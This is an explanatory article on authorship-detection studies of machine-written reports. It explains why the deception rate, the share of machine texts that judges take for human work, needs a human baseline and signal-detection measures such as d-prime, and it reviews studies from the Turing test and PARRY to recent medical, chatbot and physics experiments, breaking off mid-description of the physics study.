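# When experts mistake machine-written reports for human work: what the deception rate measures and what it does not show about capability

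## How readers are tested on who wrote a report

In recent years, researchers in medicine and several other fields have run similar experiments. They give specialists a set of texts, some written by people and some by a language model, and ask who or what wrote each one. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from large amounts of text and writes by repeatedly choosing the next word or piece of a word. The specialist's answer is an authorship judgement, and the deception rate is the share of machine-written texts that specialists judge to be human-written.

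People often cite a high deception rate as a sign of what AI can do. Plenty of other evidence shows that current AI systems are highly capable, and what the deception rate adds to that evidence depends a good deal on how the experiment works.

### A typical study, step by step

Researchers first need to collect reports written by people. Radiology is a convenient example because radiologists (the doctors who interpret scans) write short reports all day. *Can AI write reports like a radiologist?*, a 2026 study of MRI scans of the lower back, used reports from a hospital database by five board-certified radiologists with 3 to 15 years of experience. The researchers chose reports for their completeness and clinical relevance, so the human-written reports were probably a little better than the hospital's average.

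To produce the machine reports, the same team made up clinical scenarios that resembled common reasons for scanning a patient's back, and had ChatGPT-4o write a report for each. People supplied the imaging findings in the prompt, so the model wrote them up without examining a scan or working out what was wrong.

Ideally, the human and machine reports describe the same cases. Otherwise, readers may react to differences between the cases. If the human reports describe messy real patients and the machine reports describe tidy invented ones, a reader can tell them apart without considering the writing. Nakaura, Yoshida and colleagues (2023), in *Preliminary assessment of automated radiology report generation with generative pre-trained transformers*, compared reports on the same 28 CT patients by radiologists and by three successive GPT models, which worked from brief findings.

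The researchers then remove names and other identifiers. Hospitals require this for privacy, but in an authorship study it also prevents a signature or letterhead from revealing who wrote the report. The researchers shuffle the reports, and each specialist reads them one at a time and labels each one "human" or "AI".

*A study of generative large language model for medical research and healthcare*, published in 2023, includes a small test of whether physicians can tell who wrote a clinical note. GatorTronGPT, a language model for medical text, produced 30 notes, and physicians had written another 30. Two physicians labelled each of the 60 as human-written or machine-written.

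| | Machine notes labelled human | Machine notes labelled AI | Human notes labelled human | Human notes labelled AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician 1 | 21 | 9 | 17 | 13 |
| Physician 2 | 17 | 13 | 20 | 10 |
| Both | 38 | 22 | 37 | 23 |

The deception rate here is 38 out of 60, or 63%. The human baseline, the share of human-written texts that the same readers judge to be human-written, is 37 out of 60, or 62%. The physicians gave the right answer 59 times out of 120, so they could not tell the machine's notes from other physicians' notes.

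The team concluded that GatorTronGPT had passed the Turing test because the physicians had taken its notes for human work more than 30% of the time. That threshold is low, since a physician who tossed a coin for every note would very probably have labelled more than 30% of the model's notes as human.

### Who wrote it, is it true, is it good?

Headlines about results like these tend to run three questions together. The physicians' labels answer only the question of who wrote the notes.

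A report is true if it matches the patient's condition, so a reader needs the scan, the result of a later operation or other evidence to check it. Researchers can ask readers directly whether a report is true, as some did when they had cybersecurity professionals judge fake threat reports. A reader's label of "human" or "AI" does not show whether the report is true.

Whether a report is good depends on what someone needs it for. In *Conceptual proposal for LLM-generated FDG PET/CT follow-up reports in melanoma*, a 2026 pilot study, specialists in nuclear medicine imagined being the senior doctor who has to sign off the report. They answered yes-or-no questions about the quality of each text without knowing who had written it. As the cases became more complex, their ratings of the human-written reports fell, and they tended to prefer the machine texts. The sample was small, so this is at most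 a hint about quality, but the researchers got it without asking anyone to guess an author. The clinical-notes study also scored quality separately. It found no statistically significant difference between human and machine notes in readability or clinical relevance, although with so few notes it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Identifying who wrote a report is different from judging whether it is correct, as two invented cases show. A tired radiologist dictates a report that places a fracture in the left wrist, when the scan shows it in the right. A language model, given the correct findings, writes a report that names the correct wrist. A reader who correctly labels the first report "human" and the second "AI", but trusts people over machines, will treat the wrong wrist. Another reader with the same prejudice will treat the correct wrist after getting both authors wrong.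 Writing quality is separate from both authorship and accuracy, since the false report may be concise and well organised while the accurate one buries the fracture under a paragraph of caveats.

Neither the deception rate nor the human baseline measures whether reports are accurate. A false report by a person raises the human baseline when readers label it as human work, while an accurate report by a machine lowers the deception rate when readers label it as machine-written. If researchers replaced every machine report with an equally plausible false one and readers gave the same labels, the deception rate would not change.

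### From Turing's game to the psychiatrists

The idea of testing a machine by whether people can tell it from a person goes back to the British mathematician Alan Turing. His *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) describes an imitation game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with an unseen computer and an unseen person, then says which is which. The interrogator may ask about almost anything. The computer may use any tactic to mislead the interrogator, while the person tries to help the interrogator answer correctly.

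Turing's sample dialogue shows how much the test depends on the interrogator's questions, which can follow up on each answer. The interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would suit a sonnet as well as "a summer's day", and the machine answers that it would not scan. The interrogator then suggests "a winter's day", which does scan, so the machine has to give a different reason and says that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day.

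Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. The 30% threshold in the clinical-notes study comes from this prediction, though Turing probably did not mean it as a pass mark. Proudfoot (2024), in *The Turing Test*, describes a long-running disagreement over how to score the game. One rival method compares the interrogator's mistakes with those in a parlour game where a man pretends to be a woman. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, argues that Turing was proposing a thought experiment, and that nobody has run a practical test that meets its conditions.

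The version closest to a modern report study came two years later, in a BBC radio discussion. In *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, Turing and Braithwaite (1952) replaced the single interrogator with a jury. Each juror questions one hidden player at a time, the jury judges many times, and the player is sometimes a man. To pass, the machine must fool a "considerable proportion" of the jury. Proudfoot recounts that Turing saw a problem with judging players one at a time. Jurors afraid of the embarrassment of being fooled by a machine might simply answer "machine" every time. Including real people discourages this, because those jurors would be wrong whenever the player was a man. It also provides a check on how readily jurors answer "human" to any player, as the human-written texts do in a report study.

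Turing said that members of the jury "should not be expert about machines". Gonçalves (2025) argues in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* that this was partly because people who can explain a machine's behaviour are reluctant to call it intelligent, and partly because Turing wanted the test to register a change in ordinary opinion. The restriction does not exclude physicians or radiologists, who are experts on the subject of a report but may know very little about how language models write.

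Specialists of that kind first took part in 1972. Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford University, had built a program, later famous as PARRY, that simulated a patient with paranoia. The program was simple by later standards. It searched each typed sentence for patterns that it classed as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. An insult raised its anger score, a threat raised its fear score, and a rise in either also raised its mistrust score. It then picked a reply from lists its makers had written.

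Colby and Hilf (1972), in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews*, had eight experienced psychiatrists each interview a real patient and the program by teletype, without telling them that a program was involved. They then mailed pairs of transcripts, one from a patient and one from the program, to 100 other psychiatrists, told them that one of the two was a computer, and asked which. Of the 41 who replied, 21 chose correctly and 20 did not. With so few replies, the true share of psychiatrists able to choose correctly could plausibly be anything from 35.9% to 66.5%. Colby and Hilf wondered whether people who understood computers would do better, so they sent the same material to 100 members of the Association for Computing Machinery. Of the 67 who replied, 32 were right and 35 were wrong.

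Neither group did better than guessing against a program that chose its replies from prepared lists. Part of the explanation is the role the program played. Turing had allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks" in his radio discussion, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, and these would include posing as a foreigner with a limited vocabulary. Simulating paranoia also hides a program's errors, because an evasive or irrelevant answer looks like part of the illness. *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation* (Colby, Hilf and colleagues, 1971) reports that three clinicians who tried early versions of the program diagnosed brain damage, because they took its failure to understand what they typed as a symptom.

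That 1971 paper also describes a separate test in which eight psychiatrists who conducted interviews and 33 who read transcripts rated how paranoid each patient seemed. They were not told that a computer was involved. Of the 35 who rated one patient above the other, 15 rated the program as more paranoid. This is evidence that the program resembled the human patients in one respect, the severity of a symptom. The test is closer to what Colby wanted to know as a psychiatrist, and it involves no judgement about authorship.

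In *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence* (2003), Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who had pioneered programs that reproduce specialist reasoning, proposed a test of expertise. A judge from the US National Academies would question two hidden players about the judge's own field, such as astrophysics. One player would be another Academy member and the other a computer. The judge would pose problems and ask for explanations and theories, as one does with a colleague, and try to tell the two apart at better than chance. Contests would run in three fields, and the computer would meet the challenge if the judge in any one of them could not reliably tell which player was the computer.

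This comes much closer to testing competence than Turing's open conversation does, because a player who cannot solve the problems will soon stand out. But Feigenbaum saw that it had an upper limit, since a machine far better than any scientist would be easy to identify by correct results that no human had yet reached. Turing had made a related point about a man pretending to be a computer, who would give himself away at once by his slow arithmetic.

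### When the judge can only read

A specialist reading a finished report is in a weaker position than any of these interrogators. Turing's interrogator and Feigenbaum's academician choose the questions. If an answer seems thin, they can ask for the reasoning behind it, or change one detail of the problem and see whether the answer changes as it should. Oral examiners use the same method to distinguish students who understand a subject from those who have memorised it. The author of a written report has already decided what to discuss, so a reader cannot easily tell whether the author left out a topic because it was unimportant or because they could not have handled it.

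The PARRY experiment suggests how much it can matter whether judges ask their own questions. Colby and Hilf thought that the ideal judges would know both psychiatry and computing and would conduct the interviews themselves, and they conceded that their program would fail such a test. Colby and colleagues had learned from experience that interviewers who know about the computer start asking questions meant to expose it, so they did not tell their interviewers about it. As a result, the people who later had to spot the machine read transcripts that contained no such questions. Colby and Hilf were only predicting that their program would fail, but later experimenters have measured how much worse judges do when they cannot ask questions.

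The human's role also changes. In Turing's game, the human player tries to help the interrogator. A radiologist who dictated a report three years ago was trying to describe a spine, probably in the profession's stock phrases, and the researchers have since removed whatever marked the text as one person's work. These differences make human reports harder to recognise, regardless of how well the machine writes.

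Human and machine-written reports can differ in ways that experts mostly miss. In *The detectability paradox*, a 2026 study of medical reports in English and French, medical experts judged authorship correctly about 60% of the time, while software that the researchers had trained to classify the reports was right about 98% of the time.

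## What a deception rate counts and what it leaves out

The deception rate leaves out how the same readers labelled the human-written texts. A rate of 50% can therefore come from readers who are good at recognising human writing or from readers who are guessing.

### Two panels with the same deception rate

Suppose that two panels of radiologists each label 100 machine-written reports and 100 human-written ones.

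| | Machine reports labelled human | Human reports labelled human | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 50 | 95 | 145 of 200 |
| Panel B | 50 | 50 | 100 of 200 |

Both panels have a deception rate of 50%, and a headline writer could truthfully claim that AI fools radiologists half the time. But Panel A rarely mistakes a colleague's report for a machine's. When its members answer "machine", they are right 50 times out of 55, so they must be noticing something that many machine reports have and most human reports lack. Panel B's members answer "machine" equally often for both kinds of report, so they do no better than if they had guessed at random.

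Discriminability, usually written d′ ("d-prime"), measures this difference. It comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study, for example, whether people can see a faint shape. When researchers apply the theory to reports, they assume that each report gives a reader some impression of how human it seems. The impressions vary, but if readers can recognise human writing, human reports will seem more human on average than machine-written ones. Discriminability is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of the impressions around their average).

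A reader also needs a cut-off. Any report that seems more human than the cut-off gets the label "human", and the rest get "machine". Response bias describes where the reader puts it. The formulas are:

d′ = z(human baseline) − z(deception rate)

c = −½ × [z(human baseline) + z(deception rate)]

Here c is the response bias, and z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, 95% becomes 1.64, and percentages below 50% become negative. Panel A's discriminability, or d-prime, is 1.64 − 0, or about 1.6, and Panel B's is 0. A reader with no response bias who sees equal numbers of both kinds of text will be right 60% of the time at a d-prime of 0.5, 69% at 1 and 84% at 2.

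Panel A's response bias is −0.82, and the minus sign means that it leans towards answering "human". Panel B's is 0. (Papers that treat "machine" as the positive answer get the opposite sign for c and the same d-prime.)

Readers can move the cut-off without getting better or worse at telling the texts apart. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains that people adjust it to the consequences of right and wrong answers. If Panel A's radiologists stopped favouring "human" and kept the same discriminability, they would label about 21% of the machine reports and 79% of the human ones as human. If their hospital then told them to flag any report that seemed even slightly machine-written, the figures might drop to 5% and 50%. The deception rate would have fallen from 50% to 5% with no change in the machine's writing or the radiologists' skill.

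The two physicians who judged GatorTronGPT's clinical notes leaned towards answering "human" but showed no skill at telling machine-written notes from human-written ones. They judged 63% of the machine-written notes (the deception rate) and 62% of the human-written notes (the human baseline) to be human, which gives a d-prime of −0.04 and a response bias of −0.32.

If readers label every human text correctly, z is infinite, so researchers adjust the counts slightly to avoid this. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) adds half a judgement to the count and one to the total, which turns 10 out of 10 into 10.5 out of 11. The same study let participants answer "not sure" and left those answers out of both categories. That is reasonable, but it can change the result a good deal. If readers label 40 of 100 machine texts "human",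 40 "machine" and 20 "not sure", the deception rate is 40% with the "not sure" answers in the total and 50% without them.

### When 50% is chance

People often compare accuracy with 50%, as if guessing always produced that score. Whether it does depends on the base rate, the proportion of machine-written texts in the set. If 80 of 100 reports come from a machine, a reader who answers "machine" every time without opening a single report is right 80% of the time. Panel A's accuracy changes with the base rate too, even though its members judge each kind of report exactly as before:

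| Machine reports in a set of 100 | Panel A's accuracy | Accuracy of always giving the commoner answer | "Human" labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 86% | 80% | 88% |
| 50 | 72.5% | 50% | 66% |
| 80 | 59% | 80% | 32% |

In the last row, a panel with real skill does worse than someone who did not read the reports. One remedy is to calculate accuracy separately for each kind of text and average the two figures, as *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022) does. Guessing then scores 50% whatever the mix of texts, and Panel A scores 72.5% in every row.

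The last column shows the share of "human" labels that were correct, which an editor might use to judge how likely a specialist is to be right when they say that a person wrote a text. It is easy to confuse with the human baseline. In a 2024 comparison of research abstracts, *Assessing the Reproducibility of the Structured Abstracts Generated by ChatGPT and Bard*, eight experienced spine specialists answered "human" in 63 of 112 judgements of human-written abstracts and in 66 of 128 judgements of AI-written ones. The human baseline is therefore 56%, the deception rate 52% and d-prime about 0.1. The paper's text gives 48.8% as the share of human-written abstracts that reviewers recognised, but this is actually the share of "human" labels that were correct (63 of 129), which depends on the mixture of human-written and AI-written abstracts.

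Readers who know the base rate, the share of texts that are AI-written, should take it into account. *Represented but misread* (2026) used language models as judges and stated in the prompt that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from AI. Between the lowest and highest figures, the odds that a text is AI-written rise from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16. By the paper's standard, an ideal judge would shift the odds for every text by that same factor. A text that otherwise seems equally likely to be human or AI-written should get a 20% chance of being AI-written in the first case and an 80% chance in the second. Specialists in a report study may not know what share of the reports is AI-written, so their deception rate will partly reflect what they assume about it.

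A deception rate can mislead when the test includes no human texts, as an experiment in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) shows. Some participants chatted for two minutes with a single partner, which was always an AI. Others spent five minutes chatting with an AI and a person side by side, and earned a bonus for identifying them correctly. Both tests used the same small language model with the same instructions to act human. In the single chat, 18 of 41 participants (44%) were right, compared with 22 of 31 (71%) in the paired chat.

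Rahimov and colleagues conclude that the richer test makes people better at detecting AI. That may well be true, but the two percentages are on different scales. In the single chat, participants with no ability to detect AI could have scored anywhere from 0%, by always answering "human", to 100%, by always answering "AI". Without a human baseline, we can't tell whether the 44% reflects difficulty telling AI from humans or a habit of trusting people. In the paired chat, participants had to choose one partner as the human, so a general tendency to answer "human" could not affect their scores, and chance was 50%.

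When readers label texts one at a time, a deception rate has no fixed chance level. If they cannot tell machine texts from human ones, it will equal the rate at which they label human texts as human. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), people chatted with one partner at a time. They judged GPT-4 with its best prompt to be human in 49.7% of games, and real people to be human in 66%. These rates give a d-prime of about 0.4, so the judges had some ability to tell GPT-4 from a person, even though 49.7% is close to a coin toss.

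A human baseline of 66% also means that judges took a third of the real people for machines. This is called the confederate effect, after the hidden humans, or confederates, in Turing-test contests. At the 2003 Loebner Prize, a yearly contest for chatbots, both hidden humans got a rating of "definitely a machine" from at least one judge. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) suggests that people are easy to identify when AI systems are poor, but that judges become more likely to mistake a person for a machine as they come to expect more of AI. Their growing suspicion would also lower the deception rate, even if the machine's writing stayed the same. Comparing deception rates from different years is therefore risky without the human baselines.

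### The three-party Turing test

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, who also ran the GPT-4 experiments, produced the best-known recent result on passing for human. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), they returned to the three-player arrangement of Turing's 1950 paper. Their judges were not specialists and held conversations instead of reading reports, but the experiment is large and well documented, and it shows clearly what a rate above 50% means.

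The researchers recruited 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the hidden human. The interrogator saw a split screen with two text chats and knew that one partner was a person and the other an AI. The interrogator had up to five minutes to chat before choosing which one was the person. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

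The researchers tested two large language models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, with two prompts each. In the shorter prompt, they told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and they added background such as recent news. In the "persona" prompt, they also told it to answer like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, they included an older model, GPT-4o, with the shorter prompt, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules.

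| System | Chosen as the human by undergraduates | By online participants | In all games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69.2% | 75.5% | 72.8% (185 of 254) |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45.4% | 64.7% | 56.3% (139 of 247) |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26.4% | 47.1% | 38.2% (47 of 123) |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 27.7% | 42.1% | 35.5% (50 of 141) |
| ELIZA | 18.3% | 27.4% | 23.3% (31 of 133) |
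| GPT-4o without persona | 16.7% | 25.4% | 21.6% (27 of 125) |

The persona prompt, a few instructions about tone and character, raised GPT-4.5's rate from about 36% to 73% without changing the model or its knowledge. Jones and Bergen argue that this does not undermine the result, because every AI system needs some form of instruction and developers could train the same behaviour into a model. That is a fair defence of the claim that GPT-4.5 can pass for human. But the rate still describes a model together with its prompt, and a low rate may only show that nobody has told the model how to sound like a person. Bergen similarly says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear humanlike but are less able to work out for themselves how to do it.

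GPT-4o was far more capable than ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, yet interrogators judged the two to be human about equally often. Some picked ELIZA because it did not behave as they expected an AI to; one wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude".

The interrogators rarely tested what their partners could do. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often explained their choices by citing language style. Not knowing something that an AI would be expected to know was one of the more reliable signs of a real person.

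The researchers later repeated the experiment with 205 new online participants and a fixed time of 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. The extra time did not help interrogators identify the human. With the persona prompt, they chose GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games and LLaMa-3.1 in 56%, compared with 17% for ELIZA.

### Telling the two apart and getting the label wrong

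Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 185 of 254 games, or 73%, which shows that they could distinguish it from a real person, even though they usually mistook which was which. If they had noticed no difference between their two partners, they would have been guessing, and would have chosen GPT-4.5 in about half of the games, far fewer than 185. Reversing every answer would have identified the real person 73% of the time. News reports often wrongly describe the 73% as evidence that people cannot distinguish GPT-4.5 from a human.

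The interrogators must have been responding to some difference between GPT-4.5 and the people it played against, but they took that difference as a sign that GPT-4.5 was the human. In a paired choice, d-prime is √2 times the z-score of the judges' accuracy. An accuracy of 27% gives a d-prime of about −0.86, which is as far from zero as the value for 73%.

D-prime can also be negative when judges label reports one at a time, if the deception rate is higher than the human baseline. One of the two physicians in the clinical-notes study labelled 70% of the machine's notes and 57% of other physicians' notes as human. With only 30 notes of each kind, though, that gap could easily be due to chance.

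Rahimov and colleagues go further. They argue that, by the logic of the Turing test, a machine can do no better than 50%, and that judges who score below 50% suggest a flaw in the experiment. The 50% limit is right if the aim is to be indistinguishable from a person, but a score below it doesn't have to mean the experiment is flawed. Judges in a well-run experiment will score below 50% if they have a mistaken idea of how people and machines write. Jones and Bergen found such scores with GPT-4.5 in two quite different groups. They accept that a model which differs significantly from people has, in one sense, failed a test of indistinguishability. They also point out that some people come across as more human than others, so a model can beat most of its human opponents in the same way that a charming person would.

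In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) found that an AI judge could respond to a real difference between human and AI answers but label it wrongly. They collected answers from people and from GPT models to questions about short stories, and showed judges one answer of each kind, one after the other. When they asked GPT-4 to pick out the AI's answer, its d-prime was 0.79. When they asked it to pick out the person's answer, its d-prime was −1.11. The AI answers tended to be longer, and GPT-4 associated length with whichever source it was asked to find, which was correct only when it was looking for the AI. The wording of the question can therefore determine whether a judge who responds to a real difference labels it correctly.

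Human judges in the same experiments had a d-prime of 0.77 on GPT-5's answers when they looked for the AI and only 0.27 when they looked for the person. Yet a simple statistical model that used features such as punctuation, typing errors and length separated AI answers from human ones with 92.5% accuracy. A deception rate does not show whether judges failed because the texts contained no evidence of who wrote them or because the judges did not use evidence that was there, a distinction Zhao and colleagues stress.

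### Why "no better than chance" does not mean indistinguishable

Many studies find that readers' accuracy was "not significantly better than chance" and conclude that they could not tell human and machine texts apart. Guessing could plausibly have produced that result, but slightly skilled readers could often have produced it too, especially in a small study. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* acknowledges that a system can appear indistinguishable either because judges were guessing or because the experiment was too small to show that they were not.

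Suppose specialists really can identify the author 60% of the time, and a study collects 60 judgements. Only about one such study in four would have a statistically significant result, and the other three would report that specialists did no better than chance. Researchers would need nearly 200 independent judgements to have an 80% probability of detecting that level of skill.

In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built an AI system to imitate one of the paper's authors in chats with friends and colleagues. In 7 of 10 rounds, the judges picked the system over a friend who was also imitating the author. In another 20 rounds, the judges chose between the system and the real author, and picked the author 13 times. Neither result differs significantly from chance, and the team says the study could have detected only large effects. The 7 out of 10 result is compatible with a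 true rate between about 40% and 89%.

Jones and Bergen included ELIZA partly to deal with this problem. Interrogators identified the person in most games against ELIZA, so they were paying attention and the experiment could detect a large difference. It could still have missed a smaller one. Undergraduates chose LLaMa-3.1 with a persona as the human in 49 of 108 games, which was not significantly below half. But the true rate could plausibly have been as low as 36%, which would mean the students could identify the real person 64% of the time.

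An equivalence test better supports a claim that readers cannot tell the texts apart. Researchers decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then test whether their data rule out a difference that large in either direction. If a study is too small to rule it out, it has not shown equivalence. Under the usual approach, which treats a nonsignificant difference as evidence of no difference, a small sample makes the claim easier to support.

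*BEAGLE* (2026) describes an AI system that imitates students working on programming problems. In 852 judgements, 71 people labelled 62.2% of the real students' records and 56.6% of the AI's as real. Their accuracy was 52.8%, and the p-value was 0.053, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. A result above that threshold does not by itself show that people were guessing, so the team also ran an equivalence test with a margin of 0.3 in each direction.

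A d-prime of 0.3 corresponds to about 56% accuracy for a reader with no response bias. The *BEAGLE* study found a d-prime of 0.15. If all its judgements were independent, the plausible range would be about 0 to 0.29, just inside the 0.3 margin. The clinical-notes study found a d-prime closer to zero, but with 120 labels its plausible range runs from about −0.43 to 0.34, which extends beyond the margin in both directions.

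In a large study, by contrast, even a tiny difference can be highly statistically significant. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) compared documents by writers who had seen a warning about AI detection with documents by writers who had not. In 1,999 paired comparisons, judges picked the warned writer's document as the human-written one 54% of the time, with a p-value of about 0.0002. That corresponds to a d-prime of roughly 0.15, the same as in the *BEAGLE* study, where the result narrowly missed significance. Neither p-value measures how well the judges could tell the texts apart.

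### How many judgements a study really has

All of these calculations are too optimistic if researchers treat every judgement as independent. In *Confidence without consensus?*, a 2026 study, eight urologists each judged the same 60 abstracts, making 480 judgements. If one urologist believes that tidy prose is a sign of AI, that belief will affect all 60 of their answers. The abstracts also covered only 15 source studies, with four versions of each. An odd phrase in one abstract might mislead all eight readers and so count as eight errors.

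The loss of information can be large. Suppose eight readers each label 30 machine-written texts, and any two labels from the same reader have a correlation of only 0.1. For estimating the deception rate, their 240 judgements are worth about as much as 62 independent ones, or fewer if some texts are more convincing than others. More judgements from the same eight people would help only a little. Researchers who want to generalise to specialists as a group need to recruit more specialists, and those who want to generalise to reports as a whole need more source texts.

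Statistical methods can at least show the uncertainty. *Represented but misread* estimates its margins of error by repeatedly resampling texts in groups by source, so that related texts stay together. Researchers can resample readers in the same way, or use a statistical model that accounts for differences among both readers and texts.

Averages can also hide differences in skill between readers. To check for this, *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* calculates a separate d-prime for each participant. If two members of a panel of eight are right 90% of the time and the other six are guessing, the panel's average accuracy is 60%. A journal screening submissions could do much better than 60% by finding those two and asking them.

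## How often specialists mistake machine-written reports for human ones

In *Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts*, Gao, Howard and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT within weeks of its release in November 2022. They gave it the titles of 50 papers from leading medical journals, asked it to write an abstract for each, and mixed the results with the real abstracts. Four researchers from the team's laboratories labelled 32% of the generated abstracts and 86% of the real ones as real, which gives a d-prime of about 1.5.

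Scientific American covered the result in January 2023 under the headline "Research Summaries Written by AI Fool Scientists", although the scientists had identified two-thirds of the generated abstracts. In the article, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan said whether anyone could detect the abstracts was "irrelevant", because what mattered was whether they were accurate and compelling. In later studies, specialists have sometimes done much better than Gao's reviewers and sometimes no better than guessing.

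### Five clinicians and 125 spine reports

The lower-back MRI study, *Can AI write reports like a radiologist?*, mixed 104 reports by radiologists with 21 by ChatGPT-4o. Five radiologists had supplied about 20 reports each, and the researchers included a similar number from the model so that it would count as a sixth radiologist.

The judges were a radiologist with two years of experience, two radiology residents, a general practitioner and an orthopaedic surgeon. None of them had worked at the hospital that supplied the reports. They knew that some reports came from AI, but not how many. A judge who answered "human" every time would have been right about 104 of the 125 reports, or 83%.

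| | AI reports labelled human | Human reports labelled human | Accuracy | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 7 of 21 (33%) | 96 of 104 (92%) | 88.0% | 1.9 |
| Resident 1 | 18 of 21 (86%) | 79 of 104 (76%) | 65.6% | −0.4 |
| Resident 2 | 7 of 21 (33%) | 104 of 104 (100%) | 94.4% | 3.0 |
| General practitioner | 4 of 21 (19%) | 65 of 104 (63%) | 65.6% | 1.2 |
| Orthopaedic surgeon | 2 of 21 (10%) | 79 of 104 (76%) | 78.4% | 2.0 |
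| Always answering "human" | 21 of 21 (100%) | 104 of 104 (100%) | 83.2% | 0 |

(Resident 2's d-prime includes the small adjustment for perfect scores.)

Only the radiologist and Resident 2 scored above 83%. The radiologist may have had the advantage of recognising some cases, because the paper gives the same initials for this judge and for one of the three people who made up the clinical scenarios behind the AI reports.

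Accuracy is a poor measure of how well the other three judges could tell AI reports from human ones. The general practitioner and Resident 1 each made 43 mistakes, but the general practitioner identified 17 of the 21 AI reports and Resident 1 identified only three. The orthopaedic surgeon was less accurate than someone who always answered "human", yet had a slightly higher d-prime than the radiologist. The surgeon was quick to suspect AI, which led to many mistakes because five in six reports were human-written.

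Across all five judges, the deception rate was 36% and the human baseline was 81%. Individual deception rates ranged from 10% to 86%, so five other clinicians could easily have produced a very different average. Each judge's rate is also uncertain because it comes from only 21 AI reports. The radiologist's 33%, for example, is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 17% to 55%.

The paper's counts appear to contradict its conclusion that AI reports passed for human work particularly among non-specialist readers. The general practitioner and the surgeon labelled 6 of 42 AI reports as human, or 14%. The three judges from radiology did so 32 times out of 63, or 51%, and the figure is still 33% without Resident 1. The two non-radiologists made the opposite mistake more often, labelling 31% of the radiologists' reports as AI, compared with 11% for the judges from radiology. These non-specialists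 were more suspicious than the specialists, but five people are too few to support conclusions about their professions.

Resident 1's answers also show that a deception rate can be a poor measure of quality. The judges from radiology scored each report from 1 to 5 on several aspects, without seeing the scans. For both the description of the findings and the conclusions, Resident 1 gave the radiologists' reports a median score of 5 and the AI reports a median of 2. Resident 1 evidently noticed a large difference between the two sets of reports but still labelled 18 of the 21 AI reports as human, perhaps taking them for the work of careless radiologists. Two radiologists and a researcher had checked the AI reports beforehand and found no false or implausible statements, so the low scores probably reflect missing detail.

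### English and French medical reports

In *The detectability paradox*, a study from Geneva, four physicians and five medical students each judged 50 reports in English and 50 in French. The study used equal numbers of human and machine reports, and the judges were right about 60% of the time.

To make the machine reports, the researchers used one language model to extract the clinical facts from a human-written report and arrange them in a structured patient record. Phi-4, a fairly small Microsoft model that anyone can download, then wrote a new report from that record. The medical content therefore came from a person, and Phi-4 only had to turn it back into prose. The researchers also removed formatting that might have revealed the source.

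Accuracy ranged only from 58% to 61% across the two languages and the two types of document, published case reports and medical transcripts. The paper does not report accuracy separately for human and machine texts, so it gives no deception rate or human baseline. But because the set was balanced, 60% accuracy implies a d-prime of about 0.5 if the judges favoured neither answer, and a higher d-prime if they favoured one.

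The result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Nine people each judged 100 reports, and if all 900 judgements had been independent, 60% accuracy would have given a p-value far below 0.001. The researchers used a statistical model that can account for related judgements, which probably explains most of the difference.

The researchers had no French originals for the human transcripts, so they translated English ones with DeepL, a translation program, and had bilingual medical students review the results. A judge who suspected a machine behind one of these "human" texts would therefore have been partly right. Even so, judges' accuracy on the French transcripts was 60%, about the same as elsewhere.

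The paper suggests two ways its test may differ from a hospital, with opposite effects on how easily judges could spot the model's reports. Real clinical notes are full of shorthand and fragments, while the human texts in the test were polished, which probably made them harder to tell from Phi-4's. But the judges also scored the reports for quality as a separate task, and since they could do the tasks in any order, they may have picked up some of the model's habits before judging who wrote each report. The paper calls its 60% figure both a conservative estimate and an upper bound, which is contradictory, and the study has no data from real clinical notes that could show which is right.

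### Four physicists and 32 research plans

Most studies of this kind come from medicine. Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, instead tested specialists on a plan for research that nobody had done yet.

Specialists came up with eight projects without help from AI. One was to search for galaxies whose central black holes have recently brightened or faded, and another was to predict the debris that a laser leaves when it carves an anti-reflective surface. For each project, they supplied a title, a paragraph of background and a goal. A graduate student or postdoctoral researcher who worked on the topic then wrote a plan without AI. A student from outside that field gave the same material to three AI systems, ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3, and kept the first answer from each. This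 produced 8 human plans and 24 AI plans.

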